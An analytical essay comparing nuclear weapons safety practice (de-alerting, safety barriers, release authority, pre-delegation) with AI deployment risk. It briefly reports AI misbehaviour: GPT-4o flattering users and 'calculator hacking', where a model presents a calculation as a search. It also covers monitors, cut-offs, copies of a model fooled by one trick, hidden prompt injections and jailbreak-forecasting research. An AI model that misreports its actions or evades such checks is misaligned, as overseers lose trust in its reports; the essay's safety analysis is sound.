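Karas, an analyst at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, took the danger of mistaken launches seriously but doubted that de-alerting would reduce it. He tested the proposals against five criteria:

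- **Visibility.** Each side can see that the other's weapons are off alert.
- **Expense.** The measure and the inspections are affordable, including for Russia.
- **Survivability balance.** The measure does not leave one side's weapons much easier to destroy.
- **Timing equivalence.** Both sides need about the same time to put their weapons back on alert.
- **Treaty effects.** The measure does not get in the way of negotiated reductions.

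He found none that convincingly met all five. Modified alert for submarines is cheap, but the other side can't see it. Inspectors could confirm that warheads had been removed, but Russia complained about the cost of storing them, and its silo missiles would have been vulnerable to attack by American submarines, with no chance to launch first. Disabling a missile's ignition system is cheaper, but a suspicious rival might wonder whether the missile contained a spare.

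The timing criterion is there because rivals might race to re-alert in a crisis. Suppose one state needs 24 hours to make its missiles ready and its rival needs 72. If both start together, the faster state has two days in which only it can fire. If it starts 12 hours before the rival notices, it has two and a half days. Both know this beforehand, so each has a reason to start early, and the slower one might fear an attack before it has finished. Bailey and Barish add that the United States might hesitate to re-alert because doing so would look provocative, and that this hesitation would make an early attack on its de-alerted weapons more tempting.

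But those two and a half days help the faster state only if it can use them to escape retaliation. If the slower state has several hundred warheads hidden at sea, an attacker would still lose its cities. The dispute is therefore about how much retaliation is enough to deter, which also divides Glaser from the supporters of counterforce. Karas accepts this, and says that how strictly to apply his criteria depends on how much one thinks deterrence is still needed.

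His standard may also be too strict, because forces on high alert would not meet it either. In 1997 Russia typically had only 2 of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, so survivability was already badly unbalanced. His treaty criterion mattered more when he wrote, because Washington and Moscow had two further rounds of reductions pending.

### More time for the president

As presidential candidates, George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised keeping American nuclear weapons on high alert, but neither ended the practice in office. Obama's 2010 nuclear review concluded that lowering alert rates could give an adversary a reason to attack before the weapons were back on alert.

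Brown and Lewis think the debate has focused too much on the missiles and too little on the instructions given to the armed forces. They want the president to tell the armed forces to plan on retaliating days after an attack rather than minutes. Some weapons would stay on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to confirm an attack and find out who launched it. Nobody would remove parts from the weapons, so there would be no race to put them back.

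This seems the better way to prevent an American mistake. It requires a president who is prepared to lose the silo missiles and rely on submarines, which is probably an acceptable risk for the United States. It does much less to prevent a Russian mistake, because Moscow can't see the instruction and may not believe it exists. A president could also change the instruction during a crisis, when the temptation to fire early would be greatest.

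### What alert could mean for AI

An alert level describes the period between when a system is ready and when it is used. That period can last decades for a missile, but it usually lasts a fraction of a second for an AI model. The model's file may sit on a disk, or chips may hold it in memory until a request arrives, but a developer that loads the model and then turns customers away is paying for expensive chips that bring in no revenue.

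A delay would disrupt AI systems far more than nuclear weapons. If every nuclear weapon had needed an extra day to launch, the rule would not have held up a single attack in the nearly 30,000 days since Nagasaki. It might have weakened deterrence in a few crises, but on an ordinary day it would have made almost no difference. If a chatbot took an extra day to answer, nearly all of its users would leave. Switching the model off would make it useless immediately, whereas an arsenal that is off alert can still deter, especially if a few submarines stay ready.

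Some narrower systems are exceptions because they are held in reserve. A warship's close-range guns have an automatic mode that is ready but unused until the crew switches it on, and a navy could make the mode slower to switch on. An army could likewise slow the launch of AI agents that it had prepared for an attack on a power grid and was holding back. Alert levels make sense for AI functions that people seldom need, even if people use the same model for other work all day.

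### Cut-offs and staged release

The usual safeguard for a system in constant use is a cut-off that stops it when something goes wrong. De-alerting, by contrast, acts before use begins. Nuclear forces have few cut-offs. Engineers fit test missiles with explosives that can destroy them in flight on a radio command, but Karas explains that the military has resisted putting these on deployed missiles because an enemy might break the codes and such devices would gain commanders only a few minutes.

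AI is better suited to cut-offs, because a developer can stop one run and leave the others going. If a monitor watched a million runs a day and wrongly stopped one in a thousand, it would interrupt 1,000 harmless tasks a day, which is annoying but bearable. If each alarm shut down the whole model, the developer would soon disconnect the monitor.

Lin gives two conditions that make AI safer to use in nuclear work, and both also apply to switching off AI in other fields. People must be able to carry on competently if the AI fails, and whatever catches the failure must work independently of the AI. Constant use tends to undermine people's ability to carry on without the AI. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, AI had taken over much of the code review. The company could still switch it off, but would then have to slow down or accept unchecked code.

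Staged release works earlier. The developer gives a new model to a small group and widens access as it learns what goes wrong, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. This lengthens the time between finishing a model and using it widely, but the model is not sitting ready and unused. The first users run it throughout, and much of what the developer learns comes from their use. Competition also limits how long staged release can last. If anyone can download an equally capable model after about three months, holding back the original for a year would mostly protect people from that company's product rather than from similar models.

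### Waiting before AI improves AI

A waiting period is the closest counterpart to de-alerting, because it delays one particular use of a finished model. In November 2026 Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. According to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post that cites Reuters, Amodei wants a legal wait of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. The rule is aimed at recursive self-improvement.

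Such a wait is much less disruptive than switching a model off. Customers could keep using the new model while researchers worked with the old one. The developer would lose only the extra speed the new model would have brought to its research, but it would lose this again with every new model. With three new models a year, a 14-day wait would apply for 42 days a year, and Amodei's proposal would apply for 180 to 270 days.

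Anthropic's six-week training delay comes before the next model exists. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei says that no security or safety incident prompted the delay, and that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used its model to estimate that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of just 2 to 3 days. The effect is so small probably because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its competitors didn't stop.

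That estimate depends on a model of how AI research will go, which nobody can yet test, but even if the true effect were four times as large, it would be 8 to 12 days. The group would like a much longer pause. Lifland concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement, because the American lead over China is far too short for that.

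Karas's criteria are also useful for checking waiting periods. Visibility is poor, as it is for other limits on what a data centre does. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals for a law include evaluators inside each company. These evaluators could see whether a company was keeping to the wait, but they would not help with a laboratory in another country.

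The danger with de-alerted missiles comes in a crisis, when both sides hurry to restore them. The United States lost nothing in particular on the day after its bombers stood down. With AI, a rival that ignores the wait gains a little every day, even without a crisis, so it is harder for a company to wait alone than for a nuclear state to de-alert some of its missiles.

How useful a delay is also depends on what people can find out during it. In January 1995 they needed to know where a rocket was going, and a few more minutes would have settled that in almost any case. It is much harder to find out whether a new model is safe to put to work on its successor. As with Anthropic's laboratory studies of biological risk, the answer may come only after a stronger model has appeared. Fourteen days may be enough to catch crude problems but is unlikely to be enough for subtle ones, and it's far from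 clear that 90 days would be.

### AI in early warning

Early-warning systems have to run all the time, because an attack could come at any moment. An AI in constant use there could feed directly into weapons that wait on alert. Kristensen and Korda write that analysts assume AI in nuclear command is still used mainly for support work, such as predicting maintenance needs, running training simulators and routinely monitoring forces. Secrecy makes this hard to confirm.

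Lin's main example is a false alarm of November 1979, when somebody loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer. A realistic tape contains all the signals that a real attack would produce. Lin argues that an AI combining the sensor data would almost certainly have reported an attack, because only someone who looked beyond the data could have known that the alarm was false. A developer could also give the AI other information, such as the state of diplomatic relations. But no real missile attack of this kind has ever happened, so the developer would have to train and test the system on simulations like the one on the tape.

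Even a very good warning system would mostly produce false alarms. Suppose it detects almost every attack and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, an alarm has only about a 1% chance of being real, and a president who knew this would wait. In a crisis, the president might put the chance of attack that day at one in a thousand, and the same alarm would then seem about 91% likely to be real. The system would be no more accurate, and the decision would depend almost entirely on the president's own guess about the enemy.

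People also tend to defer to computers, a habit known as automation bias, and they have little time or reason to question a report stated with confidence. Existing promises to keep humans in control may not help, because some cover only the final decision.

AI could also make false alarms rarer, perhaps by resolving conflicting signals faster than a tired crew can. Saving three of the president's twelve minutes would be a real gain. Lin advises judging such systems together with the forces they serve. If a state got rid of its silo missiles, it would have no need to launch them on warning, and a mistaken report would do less harm. A mistaken report would also do less harm if a state's missiles needed a day to prepare, or if its president planned to wait days before retaliating. The case for de-alerting is therefore stronger if governments let AI interpret the warnings.

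## Accident risk under rare use and under constant use

De-alerting makes a mistaken launch less likely, but it also makes the weapons less certain to work in time. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this conflict the always/never problem in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). As Narang restates it in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3* (2019), states want their nuclear weapons to work whenever they decide to use them, and never otherwise.

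The goals of preventing accidental explosions and making sure weapons work when ordered often conflict. In the late 1950s, engineers at Sandia, the weapons laboratory, wanted to fit missile warheads with a sensor that would keep them from arming until it detected a real flight. According to Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, the Army objected that another switch would make the warheads less reliable. The objection was reasonable, because a switch that prevents an accidental explosion can also stick when the president has ordered the weapon used.

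### Accidents with bombs that nobody was firing

Early American bombs were fairly safe because crews kept the nuclear core separate until shortly before use. If the aircraft crashed before then, the ordinary explosives might go off but could not cause a nuclear explosion. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) explains that crews usually inserted the core in the bomb bay during the flight, which was impossible in a missile. From the late 1950s, manufacturers sealed the core into the weapon. Sealed weapons were quicker to use and easier to maintain, but only switches and similar parts now prevented a crash from causing a nuclear explosion.

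The United States also kept some armed bombers in the air around the clock, so that a surprise attack could not destroy them all on the ground. On 24 January 1961, one of these B-52s broke apart over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in an attack. Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer who reviewed the accident in 1969, wrote that three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms had failed or switched on during the fall. That left "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch", as Weaver quotes him. Crews had sometimes flown with this kind of switch already on, because of a short circuit or somebody's mistake.

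In January 1966 another B-52 collided with its refuelling tanker above Palomares in Spain. The ordinary explosives in two of its four bombs went off when they hit the ground and scattered radioactive material, and the United States shipped away about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation. Two years later a B-52 with four bombs crashed and burned on the sea ice near Thule in Greenland. The air force ended the airborne alert the next day.

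Official American records list 32 accidents with nuclear weapons, none of which caused a nuclear explosion. Most of the danger came from moving the weapons and keeping them ready. An early military study estimated a one in 10 million chance that a weapon in storage would cause an accidental nuclear explosion during its lifetime. For weapons loaded onto planes, it estimated a one in five chance every decade that a hydrogen bomb would go off. The one in five estimate looks too high in hindsight, but flying the weapons on airborne alert created risks that storage did not.

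### How American designers pursue "never"

On 14 March 1968, less than two months after Thule, Carl Walske, a senior Pentagon official for nuclear weapons, set two limits that designers still follow. Both apply before the weapon receives its prearm signal, an early sign of intended use such as the acceleration of a launch. Up to then, the probability that faulty components cause a nuclear detonation must not exceed:

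- 1 in 10⁹ (a billion) per weapon lifetime in normal environments, meaning conditions of storage and operation in which the weapon should stay fully reliable
- 1 in 10⁶ (a million) per accident or exposure in abnormal environments, such as a fire, in which the weapon need not work afterwards but has to stay safe

The second limit assumes an accident has happened. Some agencies had previously multiplied in the probability of a crash, so a dangerous bomb could pass if crashes seemed rare enough. Neither limit covers a launch that a president orders because of a false warning.

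Sandia's engineers concluded that nobody could tell whether existing weapons met these limits. When they burned circuit boards, wires and switches, parts that should have blocked electricity melted into new connections. They filled a room with the results to show managers and visiting officials. Their new approach rests on three principles, which Donnell (2011), in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, defines:

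- **Isolation.** Barriers keep electricity and other energy away from the parts needed for a nuclear explosion. Robust switches called strong links control the only intended way through.
- **Incompatibility.** A strong link opens only for a complex pattern of signals that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong one locks the switch permanently.
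- **Inoperability.** An essential part, the weak link, breaks before the barriers do, for example by melting at a lower temperature. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a ceiling sprinkler, which has to melt long before the steel around it.

Even the best barrier may eventually fail in a fuel fire. The bomb stays safe as long as the weak link fails first, so the designers don't need to know how hot the fire will be or how long it will burn.

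They also use several barriers at once. If two barriers each fail in one accident out of 1,000, and their failures are independent, both fail in one accident out of a million. A third such barrier lowers that to one in a billion. The military was slow to adopt the new safety features, and in 1990 only half of the American stockpile had them.

### What happens to a small risk when people take it often

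Suppose each use of something fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. All *n* uses go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The expected number of failures is *np*. For ChatGPT, the number of uses, *n*, was about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025, when it had over 700 million weekly users, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The table applies a failure rate of one in a billion to that volume and to two smaller ones.

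| Uses | *n* | Expected failures | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every warhead in the world, over one lifetime each | 12,187 | 0.000012 | 0.0012% |
| A firm that sends a model 10,000 requests a day, for a year | 3.65 million | 0.0037 | 0.4% |
| ChatGPT, for an hour | 104 million | 0.10 | 10% |
| ChatGPT, for a day | 2.5 billion | 2.5 | 92% |
| ChatGPT, for a year | 910 billion | 910 | Almost 100% |

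The first row assumes that all nine nuclear states meet the American limit for normal conditions, which outsiders can't check, and it leaves out accidents. The ChatGPT rows are probably too low now. OpenAI's *the work now within reach* reports more than a billion weekly users, who would send about 3.6 billion messages a day if they were as active as users were in mid-2025. They may be more active, since OpenAI's *building abundant intelligence* says people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. Other companies' models add to total AI use. Google's *Q4 earnings call* reports that its models were processing over 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute from customers' software alone.

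Most AI failures, such as giving the wrong date for a film, happen far more often than once in a billion messages and do little damage. The calculation matters for failures that would be serious even once, such as giving a terrorist a working recipe for a nerve agent. At 2.5 billion messages a day, keeping the chance of any such failure in a year below 1% would require a failure rate below one in 91 trillion messages.

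Showing that a rate is so low is a separate problem. Suppose testers run *n* trials and see no failures. If the failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. The lowest upper limit the testers can put on the rate with 95% confidence is therefore about 3/*n*.

By this rule, it would take three million clean tests to show that a barrier fails in at most one accident out of a million. Many of the tests would destroy the part, and Wolfgang notes that even tens of thousands of parts would be more than the laboratories would ever make for the weapons. Showing a rate of one in 1,000 takes only 3,000 tests, so two barriers at that rate take far fewer tests to verify than one barrier at one in a million. But testing each barrier separately doesn't show that they fail independently.

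ChatGPT handles three billion messages in about 29 hours, so its developer could in principle collect more evidence in two days than a warhead laboratory could in a century. But this testing involves the public, and a record without failures is evidence of safety only if someone would have noticed a failure.

### Failures per demand and failures per hour

Engineers who build safety equipment treat rare and constant use differently. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has one scale for functions needed at most once a year, such as shutting a valve in an emergency. It has another for functions needed more often or all the time, such as keeping a machine's speed within limits.

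| Safety level | Rarely needed: chance of failure per demand | Often or always needed: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

An emergency valve can be stuck for months without hurting anyone. It causes harm only if an emergency comes while it is stuck, and a regular check will probably find the fault before then. If emergencies happen every ten years and the valve fails in one out of 100 of them, an accident happens about once in 1,000 years. A speed control is in constant use, so a dangerous fault can cause harm almost at once, and the accident risk depends on how often such faults occur.

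Walske's limit for accidents is a rate per demand, because a crash is when the barriers are needed. His limit for normal conditions, one in a billion, covers a period of time. Spread over 30 years, it comes to about 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ per hour, which is more than 200,000 times stricter than the best figure in the table.

A chatbot belongs on the hourly scale. At ChatGPT's 104 million messages an hour, even the looser end of level 4 would allow only about one dangerous failure in 10 quadrillion messages, and nobody could show that a model is that good. Developers therefore add separate safeguards, such as a filter that checks the answers. How well the filter needs to work depends on how many requests the model handles. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a billion requests and the filter misses one dangerous answer in 100. At the firm with 10,000 requests a day, the model gives a dangerous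 answer about once in 274 years, and the filter misses one about once in 27,000 years. At ChatGPT's volume, the same filter misses one about every 40 days.

### Forecasting failures that testers have not seen

Developers usually test a model on hundreds or thousands of prompts before people send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate the risk from a much larger set of prompts. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt it refuses today may succeed on the thousandth attempt. For each prompt, they measure the elicitation probability, the share of answers that would show a given bad behaviour. They then extrapolate from the ten highest values to the worst prompt in the larger set.

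The extrapolation relies on a regularity from the statistics of extreme events. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in *n* reaches. Each time *n* grows tenfold, −ln *Q*(*n*) shrinks by roughly the same factor. Suppose, for illustration, that *Q*(100) is one in a million and *Q*(1,000) is one in 10,000. Between them, −ln *Q* falls by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third twice more, it reaches 4.1 at 100,000 prompts, where *Q* is about 1.7%. Testers who saw almost no bad answers from 1,000 prompts could therefore predict that about one prompt in 100,000 will elicit a bad answer at least once in roughly 60 attempts.

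Jones and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's Claude models with prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of the worst prompt, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. This improvement matters because a developer might release a dangerous model if the forecast is too low.

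The largest deployments they simulated were 1,000 times the size of the test. Going from 1,000 test prompts to 2.5 billion messages is an increase of 2.5 million times. They expect the pattern to continue at that scale but have not checked whether it does. They also assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, but someone trying to get around a model's safeguards will look for prompts that don't.

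Two later papers use other methods. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to forecast the worst of the remaining 70%. The forecasts were reliable, but the second group was little more than twice as large as the first. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) find the prompts that produce the most extreme answers, generate variations on them, keep the most extreme of those, and repeat. If each stage keeps one prompt in ten, six stages reach a one-in-a-million event. The stages' probabilities are multiplied, as with warhead barriers, but they need not be independent, because each is measured among prompts that have already passed the stage before. As few as 200 trials can be enough. However, the prompts are artificial strings of words, so the result is useful for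 comparing models but does not estimate how often real users will see a failure.

Some of these methods work by provoking failures, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that this may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes training AI agents so that a small test is enough to forecast their worst failures.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, start from real conversations instead. They remove the old model's last reply, have the new model write one, and count how often it misbehaves. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. When the true rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, against 54% for a standard set of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, it did no better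 overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as in the previous model. One forecast, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search, was 21 times too low.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says its method can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a behaviour at that limit would occur 12,500 times a day. The method is therefore good for finding common problems before release, but of little help with rare ones that would be catastrophic if they happened even once.

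### Copies that fail together

It is easier to assume that safety barriers fail independently than to build them that way. In *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (Ahn, Davydov and colleagues, 2015), Elise Rowan warns that links between a weapon's parts may become apparent only in a severe accident, and that backup parts can interact in ways that make all of them fail. Even a weak link between failures can greatly increase the chance that they happen together. Suppose two barriers each fail in one accident out of 1,000, and 1% of those failures have a cause that disables both. The chance that both fail is then about one in 91,000, compared with one in a million if the failures were independent.

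Copies of an AI model have the same weights, so they share far more than two barriers in a warhead do. If a developer has one copy check another's work, a trick that fools one will often fool the other. A different model is a better check, though models trained on similar text may miss some of the same errors. Warheads of one type also share design flaws, but they don't all catch fire at once, whereas millions of copies of a model can receive the same faulty update within hours.

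Shared causes change when failures happen, even if the average number stays the same. At a rate of one in a billion, ChatGPT's 910 failures a year could come two or three a day, or all on the day after a bad update. In the second case, most days would have no failures, and several months without one would be little evidence that the next update was safe. Hundreds of failures in one day would also be much harder to deal with than two if, for example, AI agents were deleting hospital records.

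### What constant use gives back

In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, flatter users excessively. So many people noticed that OpenAI withdrew the update within days. After the Goldsboro accident, the Pentagon took seven years to set its numerical limits and more than two decades to put better safety features into even half the stockpile. OpenAI could respond faster partly because software is easier to replace than warheads, but also because millions of people were using its product, while the weapons laboratories had a few crashes a year to study.

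The number of failures before a repair is roughly the daily volume times the failure rate times the number of days the developer takes to notice and fix the problem. At a failure rate of one in a billion, ChatGPT would fail about 2.5 times a day, with the first failure after about ten hours on average. If the repair took four days, there would be about ten failures. Ten rude or mistaken answers are acceptable if the result is a better model. But if each failure could start an epidemic, even one would be too many, and constant use would bring it sooner.

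Users are also least likely to report the failures that developers most need to hear about. They complain about flattery, but nobody who has obtained instructions for a weapon will report it. Fixes can also be incomplete. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and GPT-5.4 still did it about 35 times per 100,000 replies.

Developers may be able to learn from near misses, as Sandia did from crashes that caused no nuclear explosion. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability while a model is in use, to warn of how close it is to a forbidden behaviour. This would work for a failure that becomes gradually more likely as people send more prompts, but it would probably miss one that depends on a situation nobody has tried yet.

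### What "always" means for AI

A warhead can fail at "never" on any day of its life, but it can fail at "always" only if somebody orders an attack. An AI system can fail at either on every request. For AI, "always" means that the system is available and that the model does not refuse legitimate instructions. A service that works 99.9% of the time is down for nearly nine hours a year. Suppose one ChatGPT message in a million seeks real help with a weapon, which makes 2,500 a day, and a filter stops 99% of them but also refuses one harmless message in 1,000. The filter misses 25 dangerous messages a day and turns away 2.5 million harmless ones. A stricter setting might miss only two or three, but if it refused 1% of harmless messages, it would turn away 25 million. Customers notice refusals immediately, so the pressure to loosen the filter is probably stronger than anything the weapons laboratories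 faced.

Failing safe is also harder to define for AI. A warhead becomes useless when its weak link melts, as its designers intended. A chatbot that stops answering is usually harmless too, but an AI system that stops while guiding ambulances or a ship's air defences may cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Stopping is therefore a safe way for AI to fail only under Lin's condition that people can carry on without it.

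Incompatibility is the hardest of the three principles to copy. A strong link opens for one pattern that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, and attackers hide such instructions in the emails and web pages it reads. A developer can still build something like a strong link around a few dangerous actions, for example by requiring a person to type a code into a separate program before an agent deletes a database. That works if the agent needs the code once a month, but a person who had to type one for each of 500 steps a day would soon stop reading what the codes were for.

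## Who may authorise use: presidents, commanders and ordinary users

The United States requires codes for every use of a nuclear weapon, which is little burden because no president has ordered a nuclear attack since 1945. Only the president has release authority, meaning that nobody may use the weapon without the president's order. Advisers may object, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) explains that they must then transmit the order and carry it out. This had not changed by January 2026, when the service's *Defense Primer* (2026) described the command system as supporting the president's authority over nuclear use.

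### From the president to the crew

An order passes through several checks on its way down:

1. The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity to a military command centre, using codes from a card known as the biscuit.
2. The command centre sends the crews a short coded message containing the chosen plan and the codes they need.
3. In an underground launch centre, two officers compare the message with codes from a locked safe. They then turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another launch centre has to do the same before the missiles fly.
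4. Many weapons also contain a permissive action link (PAL), an electronic lock that keeps the weapon from arming until somebody enters the right code. Too many wrong codes disable the weapon.

The two-person rule in the third step also covers storage and maintenance, where nobody may be alone with a weapon. These checks confirm that an order is genuine but don't assess whether it is wise. Officers must refuse an illegal order but have no formal veto over a legal one.

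Permissive action links (PALs) grew out of a worry about allies' access to American bombs. In 1960, members of Congress visiting bases in Europe found American bombs on allied aircraft, guarded by little more than a lone American sentry. President Kennedy ordered the locks in 1962. Feaver and Geers write in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that such locks separate "possession from usability", so that somebody could seize a bomb without being able to set it off.

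Commanders who might have to fire the weapons were less keen on the locks. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who co-wrote the 1997 de-alerting proposal, said that until 1977 the air force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros, which would have let every crew unlock them. The air force has denied his claim.

### Permission in advance

Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* distinguishes two styles of command. Under assertive command, nobody can fire the weapons without political leaders. Under delegative command, officers can use them on their own judgement. Assertive command prioritises the "never" side of the always/never dilemma, while delegative command prioritises the "always" side.

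Assertive command is vulnerable because an enemy can kill the leaders. If a surprise attack had destroyed Washington in the 1950s, American bombers might never have received an order to attack. Dwight Eisenhower responded with pre-delegation. Instructions based on his authorisation of May 1957, parts of which he wrote himself, let commanders use nuclear weapons when there was no time to get a decision from the president.

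Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. One plan provided for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing. In 1968 Lyndon Johnson's advisers recommended changing it so that the response could be directed at only one of them. The government reportedly planned to withdraw at least some of these permissions in 1976, and the public does not know whether any remain. Britain still has a version of pre-delegation. Each new prime minister writes sealed letters to submarine captains with instructions to follow if an attack has destroyed the government.

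Pre-delegation costs almost nothing and is legally sounder than letting command pass to whichever officer survives. Its weakness is that a commander who may have to act alone needs everything required to give a valid order. A permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock on the weapon, would defeat the purpose if only Washington had the code. But without that central control, the commander's subordinates cannot tell an unauthorised order from a proper one.

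Pre-delegation can also alarm the enemy. Curtis LeMay, who ran the American bomber force, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. In the inequality for deterrence, pre-delegation raises *p*, the chance of punishment, but giving that authority to a general like LeMay also raises *q*, the chance of being hit while doing nothing. The gain in *p* may not have been necessary. With a prize of 10 and a loss of 1,000, *p* has to exceed only about 1%. A strike on Washington that had a 90% chance of preventing retaliation would still have left *p* at 10%. Eisenhower understandably did not risk the country on that calculation.

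### The same pressure in cyber defence

Feaver and Geers find that cyber defence involves the same speed, surprise and need for specialist knowledge that pushed nuclear planners towards pre-delegation. Malicious code can do its damage before a local commander has gathered evidence, let alone briefed the president. They suggest that even pre-delegation may be too slow and that some defensive responses will have to be automatic.

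They are still cautious about delegating authority, because the victim of a cyberattack often doesn't know who is responsible and most attacks do far less harm than a nuclear war. As a compromise, they would delegate defence but not retaliation. An administrator can block malicious code without knowing who sent it, but retaliating against the wrong country could start a conflict.

The United States has since also delegated authority over some cyber attacks. A 2012 directive from Barack Obama required the president's approval for cyber operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 Donald Trump replaced it with rules that allowed the defence secretary to approve many of these operations. US Cyber Command adopted persistent engagement the same year, and it can't be in contact with opponents every day if the White House has to approve each operation.

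### How many decisions one office can make

A simple queue shows why. Suppose requests for approval arrive at random, on average *λ* an hour, and the official who decides needs *τ* hours for each. The official is busy for a share *ρ* = *λτ* of the time. If the time per decision also varies at random, the average wait before the official turns to a request is

*τρ*/(1 − *ρ*).

Suppose each decision takes 12 minutes, the most a president might have during a missile attack. With one request a day, the average wait before a decision begins is about six seconds. The wait rises to 12 minutes at 2.5 requests an hour and 108 minutes at 4.5. At five or more an hour, the queue grows without limit.

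An official who must approve every use of AI can keep up by delegating or by deciding faster. Neither is a problem in itself, but delegating spreads the authority among more people, and deciding faster makes each approval a weaker check. In Gaza, by one Israeli officer's account, approval took about 20 seconds per target. Central release also depends on the person at the top knowing as much as anyone about whether to act. That may be true of starting a nuclear war, but it is rarely true of choosing a supply route.

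### Who decides to use AI in the American military

GenAI.mil is the US defence department's platform for general AI tools. *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million* (Constantin, 2026) describes its growth in the six months after its launch in December 2025. The article calls these daily users, which seems doubtful, because three months later officials were celebrating a weekly figure that was not much higher, at more than 2 million (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). About half a million people counted as "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*).

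The platform first offered Google's Gemini. It later added ChatGPT and Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). ChatGPT arrived on 31 August and is approved only for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

If 2 million users each made just ten requests a week, and each request took a minute to approve, the department would need more than 8,000 full-time approvers. Nobody would propose requiring approval for every request to draft an email. Most of these users have no authority over weapons, so giving them access to a chatbot is not comparable to giving them access to a missile.

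For weapons, the department has Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy. The version of January 2023 puts duties on people at several levels:

- Developers must design the weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They must also test them realistically.
- Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, once before formal development and again before fielding.
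- Commanders and operators must use the weapons with appropriate care and within the law of war.

The directive does not require a person to approve every attack, although many people assume it does. It exempts some weapons from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles. It does not apply to cyber capabilities, so it would not cover an AI agent built to shut down a power grid.

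The senior review is still a kind of central release. It can work because the officials approve each type of weapon once instead of approving every attack, and even a large military fields only a few new types a year. But they have to judge the weapon before they know where anyone will use it.

Commanders decide everything after that. In one day a ship's captain might read an AI summary of overnight intelligence, accept a course that software proposed and switch the close-range guns to automatic. A misleading summary could affect when the captain switches the guns to automatic, although no rule treats the summary as part of a decision to use force. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reports the military's assurance that humans make the final decisions. That assurance doesn't address how much the AI has already narrowed the choice.

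### The developer's terms of use

With AI, the company that made the model may also restrict how it is used. A government that accepts the company's terms of use gives up the uses they prohibit. Nuclear contractors never had such power. Boeing built the Minuteman missile but could not make the air force promise to spare particular targets. The closest nuclear case is NATO's sharing arrangement, in which allied aircraft would drop American bombs only after the United States released them. There, however, the supplier is a government, and it keeps the bombs in its own custody.

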